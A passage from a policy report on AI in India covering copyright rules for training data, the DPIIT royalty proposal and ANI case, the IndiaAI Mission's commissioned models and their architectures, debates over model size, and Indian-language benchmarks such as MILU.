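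A developer who has copied without permission therefore needs an exception. Section 52(1)(a) of the Act allows "fair dealing" with a work for private or personal use, including research, for criticism or review, and for reporting current events. Jain and Thakur, following MeitY's governance guidelines, say the research exception covers only non-commercial use and is unavailable to organisations. On that reading, a student could analyse a thousand novels at home, but neither Sarvam nor IIT Bombay could train a model on them. DPIIT adds that fair dealing is a defence, so a developer must prove in each case both that its purpose is on the list and that its use was fair. A developer relying on this defence could spend hundreds of crores on a model without knowing whether a court would accept it.

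The Delhi High Court took a more generous view on 24 July 2026. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for storing its articles and training ChatGPT's models on them. Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction and held, on a first assessment, that OpenAI's training fell within Section 52(1)(a). *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision on whether training a large language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop such models if developers needed licences from many sources. He added that an injunction would particularly harm the models being developed in India.

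The ruling is good news for Indian model builders, but they can't rely on it completely. It is one judge's provisional view on the facts of ANI's case, and Thyagarajan notes that it does not rule out a need for licences in other cases. A higher court, or a court that hears the full evidence, could decide differently. The ruling also concerns news reports, whereas more of the value of a novel or song lies in its expression. The economic argument concerns what would benefit the industry, which is normally a question for Parliament.

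### The licence that the committee proposed

The DPIIT committee, formed in April 2025, decided not to wait for the court and published its working paper on 8 December. The majority recommended what it calls a hybrid model, which gives developers a right to use works and owners a right to be paid.

Developers would receive a blanket licence to train on every copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, without negotiating with the owners, who could not refuse. In exchange, owners would get a share of the revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted work. Jain and Thakur write that royalties would be payable only once a developer commercialises its tool. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and the courts could review it. According to LatestLY, the committee would include lawyers, economists, technical experts and representatives of both sides, would revisit the rate every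 three years, and would probably choose a flat percentage of global revenue.

A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties. Its members would be copyright societies and similar organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or books. They would distribute the royalties to creators, including non-members who had registered their works. Developers would have to file summaries of their training data, including its types and sources, according to Digital Watch's *India moves toward mandatory AI royalty regime*. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* explains that royalties would also apply retrospectively, so companies that have already trained and sold models would owe them too.

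Suppose a company in Bengaluru earns ₹200 crore a year from a chatbot. At a rate of 2 per cent, it would owe ₹4 crore, whether or not it made a profit. If half of that went to written works and was split equally among a million works registered by their owners, each work would receive ₹20. (The rate, the half, the million and the equal split are all invented.) If a foreign company with worldwide revenue of ₹1 lakh crore also paid, it would owe ₹2,000 crore at the same rate, which would raise the payment to about ₹10,000 per work. Nearly all the money for creators would therefore come from abroad, so the scheme depends on whether India can collect it. Jurisdiction is already in dispute in the ANI case because OpenAI's servers are in the United States.

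Royalties are harder to apply to free open-weight models. If a university trains one on copyrighted books and lets anyone download it, the university has no revenue and owes nothing. A hospital that runs the model for its own staff presumably owes nothing either. But suppose a startup builds a paid legal assistant on the model and earns ₹10 crore. A 2 per cent royalty would be ₹20 lakh, but the startup did no training and the university made no money. The working paper's summary refers to revenue "generated from AI Systems trained on copyrighted content", which seems to include the startup's product. A law would have to state this clearly, or large companies could avoid royalties by giving models away through one subsidiary and earning money from them through another. Sarvam, which gives away its 105B model but also sells access to it, would presumably owe royalties on those sales.

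The licence would help least with the languages that have the least text. It covers only works that a developer has lawfully accessed, and does not require anyone to scan or hand over an archive. A publisher in Bhubaneswar with fifty years of Odia newspapers in a storeroom could not forbid training on them, but could refuse to give developers access. Permission is the main barrier for Hindi and English, which already have millions of pages online, but a minor one for Santali.

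### Singapore, China and the European Union

Jain and Thakur present the proposal as a "middle path" between Singapore and China. Adding the European Union to the comparison shows more clearly what is unusual about the proposal.

| Place | Training without asking the owner | Payment required by law | Owner's right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (proposal) | Yes, on lawfully accessed works | Yes, once the product earns money | No |
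| Singapore | Yes, on lawfully accessed works | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | No, but an owner who opts out can charge for a licence | Yes |
| China | No general exception; data must come from legitimate sources | By agreement with the owner | Yes, in principle |

The Indian proposal would pay owners, unlike Singapore's law, but it is just as strict on their right to refuse, so it isn't a middle position on that point. Jain and Thakur don't mention that owners would lose this right, although the working paper's summary underlines the sentence that says so. Their Chinese example is also weaker than they suggest, because the Guangzhou court's Ultraman ruling concerns what a model generates, not how its developer trained it. An Indian developer with a blanket licence to train could still lose a case like that.

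The EU lets owners reserve their works from commercial text and data mining (computer analysis of large numbers of works), for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. DPIIT rejected this mainly to protect small creators, who may not know that they can opt out and cannot easily find out whether a developer ignored their opt-out. The opt-out is also lost once someone copies a work and removes the notice. The committee also feared that many opt-outs would leave gaps in the training data and make models more biased.

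These are real weaknesses, but the hybrid model shares the first. A folk singer who has never heard of an opt-out has probably never heard of the royalties collective either. The European rule lets her keep control of her songs if she opts out, whereas the Indian proposal gives her no control and pays her only if she registers with the collective.

The working paper is closer to a disagreement with MeitY's guidelines, though Jain and Thakur describe it as a continuation of them. The guidelines had suggested that the committee consider an approach that enables text and data mining while protecting copyright owners, but the committee concluded that a mining exception, even with an opt-out, would not achieve the balance it wanted.

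### The objections

Most of the technology companies that the committee consulted wanted a broad exception with no payment. The industry body Nasscom, which had members on the committee, dissented in August 2025. Its proposal, which is close to the European rule, would allow text and data mining for commercial and non-commercial purposes wherever access is lawful. Rights holders could opt out through a machine-readable notice on public websites and through contract terms for everything else.

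A royalty on revenue is a serious burden for young companies. A 2 per cent royalty would take a fifth of the profit of a firm with a 10 per cent profit margin, and a loss-making firm would still have to pay. Basing the royalty on global revenue is the more basic flaw. If India can take 2 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, other countries can do the same, and twenty such laws would take 40 per cent. Charging a percentage of revenue earned in India would avoid this, but would bring in much less for creators.

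The committee replies that its scheme is easier on newcomers than other ways of paying creators, because a startup would pay nothing until it had sales and would never have to negotiate with thousands of publishers. A study for the European Parliament (2025) lends this some support. It found that, under most assumptions, a compulsory licence with a regulated rate left society better off than the other realistic options. It also found that users, not AI companies, would bear most of the cost of royalties. In India, that would make AI services more expensive for the people the white paper most wants to reach, unless they use free models.

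The court's decision has strengthened the industry's position. While the legality of training was in doubt, a royalty might have been worth paying for legal certainty. If fair dealing already covers training, companies have much less reason to accept one.

Rights holders object to losing control over their works. Every content-industry body the committee consulted wanted voluntary licensing, in which owners decide whether to license a work and at what price. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the working paper, points out that in February 2024 the commerce ministry considered existing law adequate and expected developers to get permission for commercial use beyond fair dealing. Less than two years later, a committee under the same ministry proposed removing that requirement.

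The other complaint is about price. In November 2026 the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote to Australia's prime minister about similar ideas there, warning that creators would get a tiny fraction of what their work is worth and that the market for voluntary licences would disappear. This concern is especially relevant to Indian languages. The owner of the best Odia archive could charge a high price because the material is scarce, but under a flat rate a page of Odia might earn the same as a page of English. That would weaken the incentive to digitise the texts that Indian models most need. However, the licence applies only after lawful access, so the owner could still recover some of the scarcity value by charging for access to clean scans.

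DPIIT argues against voluntary licensing on the grounds that the internet may have a billion copyright owners and nobody could negotiate with them all. Established companies already have their data, so the burden would fall on newcomers, which in practice includes every Indian team. Collective licences, in which one society negotiates for many owners, could reduce the work without making licensing mandatory. They are still rare for AI training in the EU, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, but societies in Sweden and Britain have announced some.

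The committee also cites research that found a 30 per cent fall in writing jobs after the launch of ChatGPT. This finding is a stronger argument for compensation than for copyright, because a model trained entirely on licensed books would compete with writers just as much, and the writers who lost work are not necessarily the ones whose books were in the training data.

### Where the proposal stands

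The proposal is still only a consultation paper. The department was receiving responses in early February 2026, including the Copyright Alliance's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2026). In December 2025, an official said a second paper, on whether anyone owns the copyright in what AI produces, would take about two months, according to Rediff Money's *AI Copyright* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that by 4 October 2026 the committee had still not prepared it and had gone quiet.

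Indian teams are therefore training their models under the old Act and one provisional ruling. If the government revives the proposal with its retrospective royalties, a company that sells a model today could later owe royalties on it, at a rate nobody has yet set. A team can prepare by recording where its text came from and which works it paid to access. It would need the same records if a higher court overturned the July ruling.

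## The models India commissioned and what has been released

The IndiaAI Mission chose most of its model builders before anyone had settled how they could lawfully use copyrighted text. In January 2025 it invited startups, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose large language models, small language models and multimodal models. By April it had 506 proposals, according to Jain and Thakur. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* gives a much smaller number, 67, as does Free Press Journal's *AI Summit 2026*, which says the government picked Sarvam AI from that many candidates. The likely explanation is that 67 teams applied in the first weeks and the government chose Sarvam from them while other proposals were still arriving.

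The government selected Sarvam, Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan AI in the first phase and added eight more developers in September 2025. By then, about one in 42 proposals had succeeded. PIB calls all twelve "startups", although they include the BharatGen consortium and a part of Tech Mahindra. Jain and Thakur write that experts evaluated the proposals, but do not say who the experts were or how they scored them.

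By July 2026 the list had grown to 20 proposals, 12 of them for large models. Those 12 can't be the same as the original twelve teams' projects, because one of those teams, GenLoop, is building models of only 2 billion parameters. The examples the minister gave Parliament, as *IndiaAI Mission* reported them, all came from the original twelve, so he named none of the newcomers.

The commissions also changed after the awards. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that Sarvam's original assignment was a 70-billion-parameter model. By November 2025 the plan was for 120 billion parameters, and in February 2026 Sarvam launched a 105-billion-parameter model.

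### From a large model to a small one

In the white paper's layered design, large general models are the base for small ones in fields such as farming, health and education. Jain and Thakur expect the small models to be accurate on local tasks, use less data and energy, and run on phones and other devices near the user.

Their description of this process mentions only fine-tuning and omits the step that makes a model smaller. Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so a version of Sarvam 105B fine-tuned for farming still needs about 210 gigabytes of memory. Developers usually make smaller models by distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a small "student".

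In the classic form of distillation, both models process the same text and the student learns to copy the teacher's predictions. Given the text "The brown spots on the leaves are a sign of", the teacher might assign a probability of 60 per cent to "blight", 25 per cent to "rust" and 5 per cent to "drought". Ordinary training would use only the word that actually came next. The teacher's percentages also indicate that rust is a reasonable alternative and drought is a poor one, so the student learns more from each sentence. In a simpler form, the teacher answers thousands of questions and developers fine-tune the student on the finished answers alone.

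A state agriculture department could use the simpler form to build an Odia assistant for rice farmers. It would collect perhaps 20,000 real questions, have a large model answer them from the department's own manuals, and ask agronomists to check a sample. It would then fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model on the answers and test it on questions left out of the training data. The small model might do nearly as well as the large one on rice diseases but badly on a question about crop insurance, because small models have less general knowledge.

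The small model costs less to run than Sarvam 105B because it needs less memory and less computation. Its 2 billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developers often compress parameters to half a byte each, which shrinks the model to 1 gigabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary phone. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so the small model needs about 4 billion operations per token. Sarvam 105B, which uses about 10 billion of its parameters at a time, needs about 20 billion.

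The small model therefore needs about a fiftieth of the memory but a fifth of the arithmetic. In a busy data centre, thousands of users share the memory that holds a large model, so the cost of each answer depends mostly on the arithmetic, and the small model's advantage is modest. In a clinic with one computer and no reliable connection, nobody shares the memory, and only the small model is practical.

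Few Indian models have been built in layers so far. The white paper's best example is AyurParam, which the BharatGen consortium adapted from its general models for Ayurvedic medicine. But Param-1, the text model BharatGen had released by then, has only 2.9 billion parameters. *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) describes an earlier case, Airavata, a Hindi model that AI4Bharat made by fine-tuning Sarvam's OpenHathi. Sarvam had adapted OpenHathi from Meta's Llama 2, so the bottom layer was American.

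### What the twelve teams promised and released

The table compares the model sizes in the white paper's annexe with the sizes of the models the teams had released or launched by early December 2026. The last column divides the size of the largest released model by the largest size in the annexe.

| Team | Plan in the annexe | Released or launched | Share of listed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 105B language model, with 30B models alongside | Sarvam 30B and 105B | 100% |
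| Soket AI | 120B multilingual language model | EKA-1, 26.3B | 22% |
| Gnani.ai | 14B speech model | Inya VoiceOS, 5B; Vachana speech-to-text | 36% |
| Gan AI (now Chariot) | 70B text-to-speech model | Chariot-1 language model, 10.7B; speech models | 15% |
| Avataar | AI avatars, up to 70B | Varya video model, 14B | 20% |
| BharatGen | Multilingual and multimodal models, 2B to 1 trillion | Param-1, 2.9B; Param2, 17B; speech and document models | 1.7% |
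| Fractal | Reasoning model, up to 70B | Vaidya 2.0 | Not known |
| Tech Mahindra | 8B language model; Orion agent platform | Project Indus, 8B; Orion | 100% |
| ZenteiQ | BrahmAI science model, 8B to 80B | Dhīr 2B and 5B | 6% |
| GenLoop | Three 2B models: base, instruction and content moderation | No known release | – |
| Intellihealth | 20B model for brain signals (EEG) | No known release | – |
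| Shodh AI | 7B model for discovering materials | No known release | – |

Nine of the twelve teams have released or launched something, a respectable result 20 months after the first awards. Progress was slow at first. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* put delivery at 15 per cent of the target about ten months after the first selection. By July 2026, five of the 20 models were public, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. Three more teams released models in November.

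Only Sarvam and Tech Mahindra match the model sizes listed in the annexe, and Sarvam does so partly because someone evidently changed its planned size to fit the result. The older copy of the table gives 120 billion parameters, and the white paper came out a month after Sarvam launched its 105B model.

A model with fewer parameters than planned is not necessarily worse. Developers have learned to get much more out of a model of a given size since early 2025, and a team that needs only 26 billion parameters would waste public money by training a model with 120 billion. The changes of purpose are harder to excuse, because any ministry that expected the original products still doesn't have them. ZenteiQ was supposed to build a model for engineering and scientific computing, and Avataar was supposed to make avatars for farming, health care and government.

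### Inside the Sarvam models

Sarvam 30B and 105B are the most important models in the table because they are large, open and well documented. Both use a mixture-of-experts design. A language model is a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. The first, attention, lets the model use information from earlier in the text. The second processes each token separately and normally contains most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this second part with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

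Both Sarvam models have 128 experts in these layers. For each token, a small component called a router scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. The 30B model uses about 2.4 billion parameters on each token, or 8 per cent of its total, and the 105B model uses about 10 billion. The models can therefore store a great deal of knowledge while doing only a fraction of the arithmetic that using every parameter would require. The word "expert" is misleading, because nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as Tamil or chemistry, and the divisions that emerge in training are often hard to interpret.

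A router can easily end up sending all the tokens to a few experts and wasting the rest. If one expert happens to be slightly better early on, the router sends it more tokens, so it improves faster and then receives even more. Sarvam AI reports two measures against this. The router scores each expert independently, so a high score for one does not automatically lower the others. It also adds a correction to the scores that spreads tokens more evenly.

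The two models use different kinds of attention. A model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it produces another. This store grows with the length of the text. A hypothetical model might have 48 layers, each with 32 attention "heads" that search the text separately. If every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token, a text of 64,000 tokens takes up about 50 gigabytes for a single user.

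Sarvam 30B uses grouped query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. If eight heads shared each set in the invented model, its store would shrink to about 6 gigabytes. Sarvam 105B uses multi-head latent attention, a technique from DeepSeek's published design. It stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer and computes the keys and values from that list when needed. With 576 numbers in each list, the invented model's store would be about 3.5 gigabytes. Operators can use the saved memory to serve more people on the same processors.

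Sarvam trained both models in three stages.

**Pre-training** used 16 trillion tokens for the 30B model and 12 trillion for the 105B, covering code, web pages, mathematics, specialist material and text in many languages. Most of it was one long run on short passages. Two shorter phases followed, and the last taught the models to handle long documents. Business Standard reported in November 2025 that Sarvam planned to use more than 17 trillion tokens for its large model, 17 to 20 per cent of them Indian, compared with under 1 per cent in existing models. The 105B model's 12 trillion tokens fell well short of that total, but if Sarvam kept to the percentage, 2 to 2.4 trillion of them were Indian.

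Sarvam used **supervised fine-tuning** to teach the models to follow instructions by showing them good answers. It found that most public collections of questions were too easy and too alike, so it wrote harder ones and generated the answers itself. It added records of software agents using tools and working through problems step by step. It also included questions designed to provoke harmful answers, some about risks specific to India, and paired them with safe replies.

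**Reinforcement learning** trained the models on their own scored answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, for instance by checking a mathematical result or running the code. Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the two right ones and less likely to produce answers like the other six.

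If all eight attempts at a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Sarvam therefore removed questions that were too easy or too hard, and gave the most attempts to those near the limit of the model's ability. This stage explains much of the difference between a model that can repeat mathematics it has seen and one that can solve an unfamiliar problem. Soket had not finished this stage when it released EKA-1.

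### EKA-1

Soket released the parameters of EKA-1 on 1 December 2026, four weeks after the ministry announced the model. According to Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report*, the model has 26.3 billion parameters and uses about 3.6 billion for each token. Soket pre-trained it on 6.5 trillion tokens in 39 human languages and 100 programming languages. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) puts the training data at about 7.5 trillion tokens, which may include the later phases of training.

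The design reduces the memory needed for long texts further than Sarvam's does. Only six of its 52 layers use attention. Another 23 are of a type called Mamba-2, and the remaining 23 contain the experts. Each Mamba-2 layer keeps a summary of everything read so far and updates it with each token. The summary stays the same size however long the text is, but it loses detail, so the design keeps six attention layers to look up exact names and numbers. In total, the model stores about a quarter of a gigabyte for a text of 64,000 tokens.

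In Soket's own tests with 100 simultaneous requests, EKA-1 generated 64,000-token outputs about three times as fast as Sarvam 30B. But its final training run took about 794,000 H100 processor-hours, six or seven times what the rule of thumb for Sarvam 105B would predict for a model of this size, so budgets for unusual designs need a wide margin.

Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026) describes EKA-1 as the first model of its kind that can complete tasks as well as answer questions, and says it is for sectors such as banking, cybersecurity and defence. This is premature, because Sarvam 105B was already doing such work and Soket says it will publish results on agents and safety only after it finishes reinforcement learning. Banks should wait for those results before giving EKA-1 access to accounts.

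The Mission led the investment round announced with the release. *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that about $21 million of the round's $27 million came as computing and storage. It also reports that Soket, a 20-person company, had spent two years looking for venture capital to build foundation models, but most investors preferred applications. If so, public money paid for work that private investors would not have funded, which is a good argument for this part of the scheme. Soket now plans the promised 120-billion-parameter model for early 2027.

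### Chariot-1

The annexe doesn't mention Chariot Artificial Intelligence, but IANS, citing the ministry, includes it among the first four teams the Mission selected. Sarvam, Soket and Gnani still release models under their own names, which leaves Gan AI as the team Chariot could have replaced. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan founded Chariot in 2026, a year after the selection. Bhooshan's earlier company was Gan.ai, according to *Applying Foundational AI Models* (Roychowdhary, 2023), an investor's account of that company. So Chariot has almost certainly taken Gan AI's place. It is less clear whether Gan AI changed its name or a new company received the award. The ministry should explain which happened, because the competition chose a particular team with a particular plan.

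That plan was for a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model. Chariot instead released a mixture-of-experts language model with 10.7 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, and a separate speech model for English and ten Indian languages. In October it had announced a model that transcribes speech as people talk. Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026) presents that model as more accurate than its foreign rivals.

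The language model also comes in sizes of 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, for laptops and phones. Chariot trained all three together by a method it calls nested training, and reports that this was 62 per cent faster than training them separately. The name suggests that the smaller models are parts of the largest one, and the reported speed is consistent with that. If training time depends on active parameters, and the two smaller models use all of theirs, training the three separately would take 4 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 6.4 units of time. Training the largest alone would take 4, which is about 60 per cent faster, so the two smaller models would add almost no training time. Nested training is another way to get small models from a large one, and it would suit the white paper's layered design.

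### BharatGen, Dhīr, Varya and Gnani

BharatGen has the largest award and the largest gap between plan and release. Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026) puts the award at ₹989 crore, nearly a tenth of the Mission's total outlay. This is more than twice what IndiaAI had received in total by February 2026, so most of the award must still have been a commitment. Param-1 came first, with tools for speech recognition (Shrutam), text-to-speech (Sooktam) and reading Indian documents (Patram). At the February summit the consortium launched Param2, a 17-billion-parameter mixture of experts for 22 Indian languages. Organiser's *India launches indigenous AI with Sarvam, Gnani.ai, BharatGen* (2026) reported that the consortium planned to release it openly. IMPRI describes Param2 as a step towards a trillion-parameter "mother model", which would have about 59 times as many parameters. BharatGen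 would presumably derive smaller models from it.

ZenteiQ's two Dhīr models are at the small end of the scale. They cover English and ten Indian languages, and can run on a phone without a connection, which keeps the user's data on the device. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes their main use as "document-grounded" work, in which a program finds the relevant passages in a manual or a set of rules and the model writes an answer from them. This is a sensible use of a small model because the document supplies the facts. The models would suit a soldier or a factory inspector without a network connection.

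The ministry launched Avataar's Varya, a model that makes and edits video, in June 2026. Models of this type usually start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. Varya does this in 4 steps where others take 50, according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). An Outlook Business headline calls it India's first "distilled" video model, which suggests that Avataar trained a student model to copy in a few large steps what a teacher model does in many small ones. Avataar should name the teacher, because Varya's origin is Indian only to the extent that the teacher's is. The company claims that Varya is 27 times faster and cheaper than leading models. Cutting 50 steps to 4 accounts for a factor of 12.5, so the rest must come from other improvements or from the choice of models for comparison. At the advertised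 price, ₹100 buys 211 seconds of video, or about half a rupee per second.

Gnani's 5-billion-parameter Inya VoiceOS takes in speech and produces speech directly. Most voice assistants convert speech to text, send the text to a language model and convert the answer back to speech, which adds a delay at each stage and loses the speaker's tone. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam Gnani AI launches advanced AI models at the IndiaAI summit*, the company also launched Vachana, a transcription-only model trained on more than a million hours of recordings. A co-founder called VoiceOS a first version, so the 14-billion-parameter model may follow.

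### How large the models need to be

The government has backed both large and small models, but people in and around the Mission disagree about which matter more. Outlook Business' *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt* reported that when the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw introduced Soket, Gnani and Gan AI in 2025, he said the AI world was moving "towards focused, high-impact models", although two of the models he was announcing were to have 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. BharatGen's executives told Shinde (2025), in *India's AI will look quite interesting, says BharatGen executives*, that accessibility was their priority, and emphasised voice.

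The case for small models is that most of what Indians need from AI is fairly simple. To answer someone who asks in Bhojpuri which documents they need for a pension claim, a service must have good speech recognition and an up-to-date list, and a model of a few billion parameters can supply both. If the service has to work on cheap phones for hundreds of millions of people, a small model may be the only affordable option.

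Supporters of large models reply that small models get much of their quality from large ones. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model, whose mistakes and omissions limit what the student can learn. This is a good argument that India needs access to a strong large model, but India doesn't necessarily have to train that model itself. An Indian team can use a foreign open-weight model as the teacher, as Sarvam did with DeepSeek R1 for Sarvam-M, though Sarvam found slanted answers in the resulting data. An Indian teacher model would be most useful in subjects such as history, law and religion, where people care whose account the student learns.

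Agents are a stronger reason to build large models, because they carry out long series of steps in which an early mistake can ruin everything after it. If a small model gets 98 per cent of steps right and a large one gets 99.5 per cent, hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single question. But over 50 steps, if no one catches the errors, the small model would finish 36 per cent of jobs correctly and the large one 78 per cent.

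A cheap model can partly address this problem by trying again when a program can check the result. A model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 97 per cent of the time. For this reason, EKA-1 is designed to make long outputs and repeated attempts cheap to run. Retrying works for code that comes with tests, but not for a bank transfer, which the agent has to get right the first time.

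The builders are moving towards larger models. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam plans to train a model of more than a trillion parameters and sell access at a fifth of its global rivals' price. Soket wants to reach the same size and is already using EKA-1 to help train a larger model for mathematics and code. Training a model that large can take less computing than its size suggests. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion on each token. Training a similar model on 12 trillion tokens would take about three times as much computing as the final run of Sarvam 105B, which India's shared pool could supply.

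Model size should probably match the job. Small models make sense for voice services, form-filling and answering questions from a known set of documents, and India could have many of these soon. Agents in banking or cybersecurity need the best model available, which for now will usually be foreign. One or two large Indian models are worth having to help train smaller ones and as a fallback. Having three separate teams work towards trillion-parameter models is harder to justify when none has yet shown that many people use its smaller models.

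### Who uses the models

Evidence that the models are being used is limited. Sarvam AI says both its models are in production, with the 30B running Samvaad, its platform for conversational agents, and the 105B running its Indus assistant, but this doesn't show how many people use them. PIB describes Sarvam's projects with state governments, which are mostly plans. They include work on mining, industrial safety and training in Odia, and a research park in Tamil Nadu with a 20-megawatt data centre. Soket is working with defence, banking and financial technology organisations but has no paying customers yet, according to 中财网, which is unsurprising because its model's parameters had only just been released.

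The largest claim is about a company outside the twelve. Madgula writes that models from the BharatGPT group power the assistant of IRCTC, the state railway's ticketing company, and handle millions of queries a day. The assistant dates from 2018, before large language models were in wide use, so its traffic is evidence that Indians will use a conversational service in their own languages, but much weaker evidence that such a service needs a new foundation model.

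In a July reply to Parliament, the minister counted 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions from the Mission's hackathons and challenges, and described the small sector models as "at various stages of development and deployment". Neither figure shows how many people use each tool. The ministry could ask each team it supports to report how many tokens its models produce each month, split between paying customers, government departments and free trials. The count would not include downloaded copies of open models, but it would still show whether users want the 2-billion-parameter models or the 105-billion-parameter one before the government pays for a trillion-parameter model.

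## Testing models in Indian languages

Before a ministry pays for a 105-billion-parameter model or settles for a 2-billion-parameter one, it needs to know how well each would do the job in its users' languages. The usual way to find out is to run both models on the same benchmark and compare their scores.

Jain and Thakur want benchmarks to help regulators as well as buyers because, they argue, benchmarks make fairness, accountability and transparency measurable.

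A rule that models must treat speakers of all languages fairly is too vague to enforce, but a regulator could use a benchmark to check whether a model scores more than five points lower in Odia than in Hindi on the same 1,000 questions. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Benchmarks can't test accountability or transparency in this way, because no set of questions put to a model can show who will compensate a farmer for its bad advice or what text its developer trained it on.

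The white paper gives four reasons why India needs tests of its own:

- Indians write in many scripts and dialects, and often type their languages in Roman letters. Global tests rarely cover this.
- Systems that serve the Indian public have to understand local customs, references and public services.
- Indian society has its own lines of discrimination, which tests from other countries miss.
- Departments need standard, repeatable tests to compare models and decide which ones qualify for a contract.

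The point about contracts is an argument for a common test, wherever the test is made. The other points are good arguments for Indian content in the tests. BBQ, a well-known American test of social bias, covers nine categories, including race and religion but not caste, as MeitY pointed out in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a paper on its own tests.

### What a buyer needs from a test

A procurement officer can learn little from a model's test score if the model was trained on the questions. For *MILU*, Verma, Khan and colleagues (2024) collected exam questions from public websites and then published them as a test. A developer who trains a model on a large copy of the web has probably included some of the answers by accident. Testers could avoid this cheaply by using only exam papers written after the developer stopped collecting data, since national and state bodies in India write new ones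 every year.

The test also needs enough questions. A model that would get 80 per cent of all possible questions right will often score 60 or 100 per cent on a sample of five. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 questions and about 2.5 with 1,000.

Then the buyer needs a pass mark that suits the job, but Jain and Thakur give none for any of the benchmarks they list.

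Finally, the tester should have no stake in the result, which is hard to arrange in such a small field. Verma, the first author of the MILU paper, was working at Sarvam AI by September 2026. MeitY has written its own tests, but it also pays for many of the models. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released a broad set of tests in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), and native speakers checked the translated questions. However, NVIDIA makes models and supplies the companies whose models would be tested.

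India has some of the infrastructure for testing models. Bhashini, the government's language technology platform, lets people submit test data and models through a system called ULCA, and its partners are building public rankings for translation and speech. The Bureau of Indian Standards is working with companies and universities on testing protocols. India also has plenty of test questions, but most are public, and the white paper names no body that would test models on questions they haven't seen before a department buys them.

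EKA-Eval, one item on the white paper's list, is a program for running other people's benchmarks. The white paper lists over 35 benchmarks in it, and *Eka-Eval* (Sinha, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) now reports more than 55, including 23 multilingual ones. Users can choose a model and tests on a web page without writing code. Eleven graduate students compared it with five similar programs and rated it the easiest to use, and it took half as long to set up as the next fastest. This ease of use helps a department with no AI engineers, but the benchmark questions are still public. One *Eka-Eval* author works at Soket AI, and another, Mayank Singh, reviewed the white paper.

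### Exam questions and translated passages

MILU tests knowledge with about 79,600 multiple-choice questions in ten Indian languages and English, drawn from over 1,500 exams. The questions cover 42 subjects according to the white paper, but 41 according to the November 2024 version of the MILU paper. MILU was inspired by the American test MMLU, which has a question about the sound wave from a guitar string. MILU has one about the vibrations of a sitar. Another MILU question asks which waves FASTag, India's electronic toll system, uses at toll gates.

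Verma and colleagues tested 42 models. GPT-4o came first with an average of 74.7 per cent, ranging from 81.8 in English to 70.1 in Odia. Sarvam's two early models, each with about 2 billion parameters, scored around 30; guessing would score 25. Models generally did worse on arts and law than on science, which supports the white paper's point about culture. Sarvam-M later scored 75 per cent, close to GPT-4o's average, but Sarvam ran that test itself and may have used different settings.

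MILU relies more on translated questions in some languages than in others. Whenever a language had fewer than 100 questions in a subject, the team added questions translated by GPT-4o from the English set. Only 115 of the 14,837 Hindi questions were translated, compared with about 69 per cent of the Odia questions and 83 per cent of the Punjabi ones. The English set also came from Indian exams, so the translated questions can still concern India. But the Odia average is not a reliable guide for a buyer who wants to know how well a model understands local history in Odisha.

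MILU also can't show how well a model writes, because the model only has to pick an answer. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *IndicGenBench*, tested writing in 29 languages, from Hindi to Bodo and Tibetan. The tasks are summarising, translating and answering questions from a passage. In one item, the model reads an English paragraph about Rajiv Gandhi and a question in Telugu asking who was prime minister of India in 1989, and has to answer in Telugu. (V. P. Singh also held the post that December, but the answer has to come from the paragraph.)

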